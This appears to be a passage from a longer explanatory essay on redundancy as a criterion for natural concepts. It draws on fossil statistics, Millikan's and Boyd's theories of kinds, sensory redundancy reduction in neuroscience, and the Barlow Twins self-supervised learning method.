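For a rare kind, we can calculate how the information grows with each specimen. Suppose palaeontologists want to know the average length of a species' thighbone. Before they find any, their uncertainty about the average is normally distributed with variance s². Individual bones differ from the average independently, also with variance s². After n specimens, the variance of their uncertainty about the average M falls to s²/(1 + n), so the specimens have given them

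I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ) = ½ log₂(1 + n) bits.

| Specimens | Information about the average (bits) | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Share of the information in half the specimens | Information about the next specimen (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 s | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 s | 63% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.30 s | 75% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.10 s | 85% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 0.01 s | 92% | 0.50 |

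The species becomes a good abstraction gradually as the number of specimens grows, not at a particular threshold. Wentworth and Lorell say that three tosses of a bent coin have no natural latent, whereas 1,000 tosses split into two batches do. When a reader asked how the two cases fundamentally differed, one of them replied that three tosses just give much worse error bounds.

Two fossils look more useful in the last column than in the other columns. Because individuals vary, even knowing the species' average exactly would give only half a bit of information about the next thighbone. Two fossils provide more than half of that amount.

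Many features also vary much less within a species than between species. If the variance of our uncertainty about a species' average is r times the variance among individuals, n specimens give ½ log₂(1 + rn) bits about that average. With r = 100, one specimen gives 3.33 bits, as much as 100 thighbones in the table. The number of toes or the shape of a tooth may be like this, which helps explain how a biologist can reasonably describe a new species from a single skeleton. Chemical elements are an extreme case. Every atom of the synthetic element rutherfordium has 104 protons, so one atom is enough to establish the number for all of them.

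The calculation assumes that the specimens are independent, but two fossils from one site may not be. If both animals were young females, features of young females could look like features of the species. A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post describes a similar mistake, in which someone who has seen only firs has a concept of "tree" that doesn't fit an acacia. Another reader points out that averages are unreliable for events such as earthquakes and pandemics, where one extreme case can outweigh all the others. A better latent for such events is the rate at which larger cases become rarer.

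We should also distinguish a rare species from one that rarely left fossils. A species known from two fossils may have had millions of living members, any of which would have revealed much about the others. In that case, information about its general properties was highly redundant, although we can observe little of that redundancy.

### Millikan's substances and Boyd's clusters

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a similar idea long before Wentworth. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, Millikan (1998) argues that concepts of Mama, milk and mice have the same basic structure. What we learn about each in one encounter is useful in another. We can discover once that cats eat fish, that a man called Xavier knows Greek, or that ice is slippery, and expect it to remain true. Other discoveries don't carry over, such as that a cat is black or that Xavier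 is asleep.

Millikan calls such things *substances*. The category of red squares is not one, because seeing one red square teaches us nothing about the next that we couldn't learn from red things and squares separately.

For Millikan, the chunks that carry redundant information are encounters. This is a natural way to treat the Moon and a species alike, since we can meet the same object again or meet another member of the same kind. Millikan also discusses the view that a species is a single scattered individual, which most biologists and philosophers favour, according to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*. The redundancy calculation is the same whether animals are members of a species or parts of it, because the chunks are the same animals.

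The approach suits single events less well. We can't encounter the French Revolution again, only its traces and consequences. Millikan allows that some types of event may be substances but sets them aside.

Some psychologists doubt that concepts of individuals, stuffs and kinds are so alike. *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) argues that even infants distinguish kinds from individuals, and objects from stuffs. Millikan replied in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* that her claim, properly understood, is compatible with this evidence. The redundancy criterion doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns where information is found. An infant could apply different rules to Mama and to mice and still rely on repeated information in both cases.

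Millikan also requires that the information carry over for a reason, not by coincidence. The redundancy criterion excludes coincidences too, but it uses probabilities to do so and doesn't require anyone to identify the cause. For example, if two painters happen to put purple in the same corner, the match doesn't count unless it was predictable.

Richard Boyd's theory of *homeostatic property clusters* gives the cause a larger role. On this view, a kind is a group of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and no single property is essential. For example, members of a species resemble one another partly because they interbreed, and a dog with three legs is still a dog. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) say this theory is becoming the received view in the philosophy of science, but argue that it neglects many kinds that scientists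 use. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) drops the mechanism and requires only that the properties form a stable cluster, so that finding some of them makes the rest probable.

Slater's version is very close to redundancy if we treat the properties of one animal as the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about dogs: we can recognise a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome. But a property cluster need not pass the mediation test. Large dogs tend to have deeper barks than small ones, so size and bark remain correlated even after we know that the animal is a dog.

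Boyd's mechanism is useful even when we have only two fossils of a species, because knowing why its members resemble one another gives us a reason to expect a third fossil to be similar, beyond the similarity of the first two.

### Concepts that the criterion might miss

A reader asked Wentworth whether a "blob of random noise" counts as a good abstraction. Two such blobs give no information about each other's particles, but people recognise both as noise. Wentworth replied that if the blobs have the same average and spread, those numbers are the abstract information. If they have nothing in common, the blob is not a natural abstraction, at least in a theory based only on information.

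I don't think noise is much of a problem, provided the observer doesn't know in advance that it is noise. Suppose a screen is equally likely to be entirely black or to show static, in which each pixel is black or white at random. A patch of 20 pixels of static is entirely black about once in a million times, so nearly any patch of that size reveals whether the screen shows static. Once we know the screen shows static, the patches are independent. "This is static" is therefore very nearly an exact natural latent, although the static itself has no pattern.

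Mathematical concepts are a more serious omission. A *group* is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square. A theorem about all groups applies to each of them, so the concept makes one piece of knowledge useful in many places. But in ordinary probability theory, every mathematical truth has a probability of one, so it has no entropy and no chunk can provide information about it.

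Wentworth expects he will need to extend the theory beyond mutual information to cover mathematical groups. He thinks most of its structure will carry over using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the relations between them, but says he lacks the expertise to do this. *A Test Suite for Concepts* leaves out mathematical concepts.

Concepts based on use are less clear. A reader of that post doubts that "chair" is natural, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. But Millikan quotes the psychologist Frank Keil's observation that the length of human limbs determines some of a chair's dimensions. One chair is therefore a fair guide to the seat height of the next, so chairs contain some redundant information beyond their use.

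### Repeated information without a concept

The criterion also admits information that nobody has a concept for. Any patch of a gear that reveals its speed in whole revolutions per minute also reveals whether that number is prime. If the speed has 1,000 possible values, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no questions about it, and all of them can be answered from any such patch.

The mediation requirement excludes each of these questions on its own, because knowing only that the speed is prime leaves the patches strongly correlated. But the requirement doesn't determine how to describe the information that remains. A turning gear's speed and temperature together contain the same information as its speed and the product of the two, so a natural latent could use either pair, even though mechanics have no word for the product.

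Wentworth and Lorell's discussion of gases suggests a solution. In a single cylinder of gas, any two of temperature, pressure and density determine the third, so any pair describes the gas equally well. But if two cylinders push against each other through pistons, their pressures become equal, while their temperatures can differ. If they exchange heat instead, their temperatures become equal. The wider system therefore gives a reason to treat pressure and temperature as separate concepts. Similarly, two gears on one axle turn at the same speed but may differ in temperature. A gear and its stationary housing can have the same temperature, although only the gear turns. In both cases, the product of speed and temperature generally differs between the two parts.

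Another reader of their post raised the problem of narrow categories, such as grey dogs with three legs. Even 20 dogs can form more than a million groups, and no mind could learn a concept for each. But we learn very little from most of these groups. We already know that the dogs are grey and three-legged because we chose them for it, and whatever else they share is mostly true of dogs in general. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes the same point about "round and green things", a category that corresponds only to the properties used to pick out its members.

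### A ranking over chosen chunks

Redundancy is not sufficient for a concept, since any patch of a gear reveals whether the gear's speed is prime as easily as it reveals the speed itself. It is also not necessary for every concept, unless somebody extends the theory to mathematics. It is probably necessary for concepts that people learn from different observations of the physical world and then use to understand one another, but that requirement is weak if we can choose the chunks afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) likewise treats shared properties and support for induction as necessary but not sufficient for a natural kind, because white things share a property without forming a kind.

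The criterion works better as a ranking of candidates over chunks chosen in advance. For two batches of 50 thighbones from one species, the species' average length is a better latent than whether that average is an even number of millimetres, because knowing whether it is even explains almost none of the correlation between the batches. The ranking may leave some pairs of candidates undecided, since one can have less mediation error and the other less redundancy error. It also provides no common scale for comparing candidates judged over different chunks, such as the Moon over its rocks and the French Revolution over its archives.

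## Redundancy reduction in the senses

Many neuroscientists have argued that the senses work well because they remove redundancy, though we might expect brains to favor it if good concepts consist of information found in many places. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews the long-standing assumption behind this argument, that evolution and development fit sensory neurons to the statistics of the signals they receive.

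Part of the conflict is about the word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined redundancy by the capacity that messages leave unused. As a fraction, it is

redundancy = 1 − H/C,

where H is the average information in a message and C is the most that the channel could carry. Suppose we know that a coin lands heads nine times in ten and record each toss as a 0 or a 1. The record is 53% redundant by this definition, although no toss helps to predict another. But copies waste capacity too, so the rotation speed that every patch of a gear reveals is redundant in both senses, and the conflict doesn't go away.

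### Guessing a picture of an ink bottle

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, demonstrated the redundancy of a picture with a guessing game. The picture showed an ink bottle on the corner of a desk and had 4,000 cells, each white, black or brown. Six people who couldn't see it guessed the colour of one cell at a time, moving on only when they were right. They made between 13 and 26 errors each, while random guessing would produce about 4,000. Attneave estimated that the picture contained at most 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5% redundant.

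The errors came mainly at edges, where the colour changes, and especially at corners, where an edge changes direction. Attneave drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 such points with straight lines. He suggested that a major function of perception is to "strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation".

Attneave also made a grid of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random. The grid has no redundancy, yet it looks like an even texture. He concluded that when a scene contains far more information than people can take in, they average out the details that appear only once and keep the statistics that hold throughout. Wentworth's criterion would select the same statistics, as it did for the screen of static.

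### Sending a sum and a difference

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He compared this to a newspaper, which doesn't report that the sun set last night because readers can assume it did.

In his simplest example, two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two leave it. A and B are usually silent, and B hardly ever fires without A. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average sends none for the most common input pattern and two for the rarest. If A and B are both silent 90% of the time, both fire 8% of the time, A fires alone 1.9% and B fires alone 0.1%, this code cuts the average number of impulses from 0.18 to 0.10. One of the outgoing fibres then fires exactly when A and B differ.

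The same trick works for two neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Suppose the brightness of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 levels, and their correlation is 0.95. Sending both to the nearest level takes about 13.9 bits. We could instead send half their sum and their difference,

A = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and D = X₁ − X₂.

Brightnesses of 140 and 134, for example, become 137 and 6, and the receiver recovers them as A + D/2 and A − D/2. (If the sum is odd, we can round A down, and the receiver can tell because D is also odd.) Neighbouring pixels rarely differ much, so D has a standard deviation of only about 9.5 levels and takes 5.3 bits. A takes 6.9 bits, for a total of 12.2. The saving of 1.7 bits equals the mutual information between the pixels, because the new code sends the information they share once instead of twice.

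Either pixel alone gives about 2.7 bits of information about A but only 0.02 bits about D, so the redundancy criterion favours average brightness as a concept. But A and D are independent, so the new code hides this redundancy, as the Fourier transform hid the tide in a harbour. We can't judge a brain's concepts by looking for repetition in its signals, because an efficient code could have removed the repetition that made those concepts worth having.

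### Evidence from flies and salamanders

*Predictive coding* (Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs, 1982) proposed that eyes subtract the predictable part of their signals. The receptors around a point supply an estimate of its brightness, inhibition subtracts this estimate, and the next neuron transmits only the error. If neighbouring receptors' signals have a correlation of 0.95, predicting from just one neighbour reduces the typical size of the signal to 31% of the original. The neuron can then use its limited range for finer detail, which stands out better against the neuron's own noise. Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii describe such subtraction as a way to fit information from many receptors into far fewer neurons.

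The theory also implies that inhibition should weaken in dim light. Each receptor then catches few photons, so its signal is noisy and predicts its neighbours' signals poorly. If the noise is as large as the signal, the correlation between neighbouring readings falls to about 0.48, and subtracting the value predicted from one neighbour reduces a reading's typical size by only 12%. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs confirmed this weakening in the first neurons after the receptors in a fly's eye. This is good evidence for the theory, because a fixed rule such as "neighbours inhibit each other" would not have predicted it.

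The evidence from salamanders is less favourable. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, recorded from retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. This nerve is the narrowest point in the visual pathway, as *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes*, a commentary on their work, points out, so it is where we would most expect compression. They showed film clips to the retinas and measured how much information each cell, and each pair of cells, gave about the film. For cells a and b with responses R_a and R_b to a stimulus S, they defined redundancy as

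[I(R_a;S) + I(R_b;S) − I(R_a,R_b;S)] / min{I(R_a;S), I(R_b;S)}.

This is zero if the cells give independent information and one if everything that one cell reveals can also be learned from the other.

Most of the 1,838 pairs were nearly independent, though a few close neighbours reached about 50% redundancy. But each cell has many neighbours. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell shares more than 5% of its information with about 114 others, and that its information appears about 11 times over among them, or six times if they counted only pairs that shared more than 10%.

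These totals are sums over pairs of cells, so they can't show whether a cell's neighbours all repeat the same part of its message or each repeat a different part, like the owners on the street of fences. A typical neighbour also shares only about a tenth of the message, so no single neighbour would be enough to recover it. The retina is therefore much less redundant than a gear, where any patch is enough.

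Most of the repetition among retinal cells comes from the retina's own wiring rather than from correlations in the scene that survive compression. When the researchers showed the retina a flickering checkerboard, which has hardly any correlations to remove, the information in a typical cell still appeared about 10.8 times over.

### Barlow changes his mind

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that he had been wrong to emphasise compression. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, but the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. The cortex can't receive more information about a scene than the nerves deliver, so if its neurons have more total capacity than the nerve fibres, redundancy must rise.

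Barlow also argued that a compressed code would make learning difficult. An animal needs to count how often it has seen different objects to judge what is likely to happen. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,000 objects its own pattern, but each neuron would then be active for about half of the objects, so no single neuron could count how often the animal had seen one of them, such as a hawk. In a simple model that Barlow cites, reliably counting how often each of R objects appears takes about R neurons, while telling the objects apart takes only log₂ R.

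Barlow still thought redundancy was important, but now as a source of knowledge. Apart from what it inherits, an animal's knowledge of the structure of its environment comes mainly from regularities in what it senses. He wrote that what matters is "knowledge and recognition of the redundancy, not its reduction", and that a good code should make hidden regularities explicit. This is close to Wentworth's position, although Barlow's regularities also include simple differences in how often things occur.

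### Storing a repeated fact once

The two positions are compatible if redundancy in the world shows what is worth representing, and a brain with limited capacity then stores it only once. Attneave had already described how this could work. If the same shape appears several times in a picture, we can describe it once and list the other positions. If the shapes are only similar, we can describe what they have in common and how each one differs.

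Suppose a picture contains 20 identical leaves, and it takes 200 bits to describe a leaf's shape and 20 to give its position. Describing every leaf separately takes 4,400 bits, while describing the shape once and then listing the 20 positions takes 600. To find the shorter description, we have to identify the repeated shape, which is also the information the redundancy criterion selects.

However, compression alone doesn't single out the shape as a concept. The short description still includes all 20 positions, just as the code for two pixels still uses 5.3 bits for their difference. Barlow stressed that a true redundancy-reducing code is reversible, so it discards nothing. Choosing what to discard requires another principle. Dropping whatever appears in only one place works for a random texture but would be a bad rule for a driver, who needs to notice a single child stepping into the road.

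Storing information once is also risky if neurons are unreliable. If a neuron signals a yes-or-no fact incorrectly one time in ten, the majority of 11 such neurons is wrong only about three times in 10,000, provided that their errors are independent. Puchalla and colleagues suggest error correction as one possible use of the retina's redundancy, but add that the redundancy may have no use. Barlow gave another reason for copies in 1961. After the brain has removed redundancy from its information, it has to copy the result and send it to every part that needs it.

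Artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, let researchers vary capacity directly. *Shannon observables* (2025) measured how one such network represented handwritten digits as it learned to recognise them. Information about which digit was shown became more redundant across the units and depended less on particular ones. In a second type of network, which compresses pictures in a narrow layer and then reconstructs them, widening that layer increased redundancy. Both results fit a weaker version of the claim, in which tight limits on capacity favour storing information once and spare capacity leaves room for copies.

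*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closer to testing the conditions for a natural latent. In an experiment it describes, researchers kept a random group of units in the wide final layer of image-classifying networks and switched off the rest. Above a certain size, the group worked about as well as a complete network of the same width as the group. A linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer from such a group, explaining nearly all of the layer's variance.

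If we treat these groups of units as the chunks and the state of the whole layer as the latent, mediation holds automatically, so only redundancy is in doubt. The reconstruction suggests that redundancy nearly holds when measured by variance, but even a small unexplained part could contain many bits of fine detail. The experiment also tested only copies inside a network, so it can't establish that the information was redundant in the world.

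### Barlow Twins

A method named after Barlow rewards one kind of redundancy and penalises another in the same formula. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, used it to train a network on photographs without labels. They made two distorted copies of each photograph by cropping it at random and sometimes blurring it or changing its colours. The network turned each copy into a list of numbers, or *features*. Over a batch of photographs, let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation between feature i of the first copy and feature j of the second. Training minimises

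L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first term is smallest when each feature agrees across the two copies. The second is smallest when different features are uncorrelated, and the constant λ sets how much this counts. With only two features, the possibilities include:

| What the two features measure | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random numbers | 2 | 0 |
| Roundness, twice | 0 | 2λ |
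| Roundness and furriness, if these are uncorrelated | 0 | 0 |

The two copies are what this report calls chunks, and the first term favours features that can be recovered from either copy. The second term stops the network from storing the same feature twice, which pushes it to capture more of what the copies share and brings its representation closer to the largest redund.

To test the result, Zbontar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort photographs into 1,000 categories using the network's output. It was right 71.4% of the time with both terms, 57.3% with only the first, and 0.1% with only the second, which is no better than guessing. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the term for agreement between views. With longer training, the method reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for a network trained on labels. This is encouraging for the redundancy criterion, because the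 network learned much of what it needed to recognise human categories without labels.

The second term compares features only in pairs. A feature that records the parity of two others is uncorrelated with each of them, so the formula doesn't penalise it, even though the feature adds no new information. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) builds on Barlow Twins to deal with redundancy among larger groups of features.

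### Information in only one view

Barlow Twins assumes that whatever matters appears in both copies, and researchers determine what that includes when they choose the distortions. If they change the colours at random, the colour of one copy poorly predicts the colour of the other, so training gives the network little incentive to encode colour. That does little harm if the task is to tell dogs from chairs, but it could ruin a network meant to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones. Zbontar and colleagues found that removing some types of distortion made their network less accurate, and suggested that the choice of distortions controls what the method learns. As with partitions, someone has to choose the views before redundancy can be used to identify abstractions.

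Cropping can also leave the useful information in only one copy. Suppose half the photographs in a collection contain a small bird, and each random crop has an independent 50% chance of including it. A feature that indicates whether a bird is visible then has a correlation of only one third between the two copies. A feature that indicates whether the photograph shows a lake might agree almost perfectly, so training would favour the lake feature even if the user wanted to find birds.

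*Barlow Graph Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Network Embedding* (2021) reports a failure of this kind with data about links, such as friendships between people. An earlier adaptation of Barlow Twins made its two views by deleting random links and hiding some details about the members. It worked for sorting members into categories but did worse at predicting which of them were linked. A friendship could appear in only one of the views, and the formula did not reward the network for retaining it. The paper proposes adding a separate objective for preserving links.
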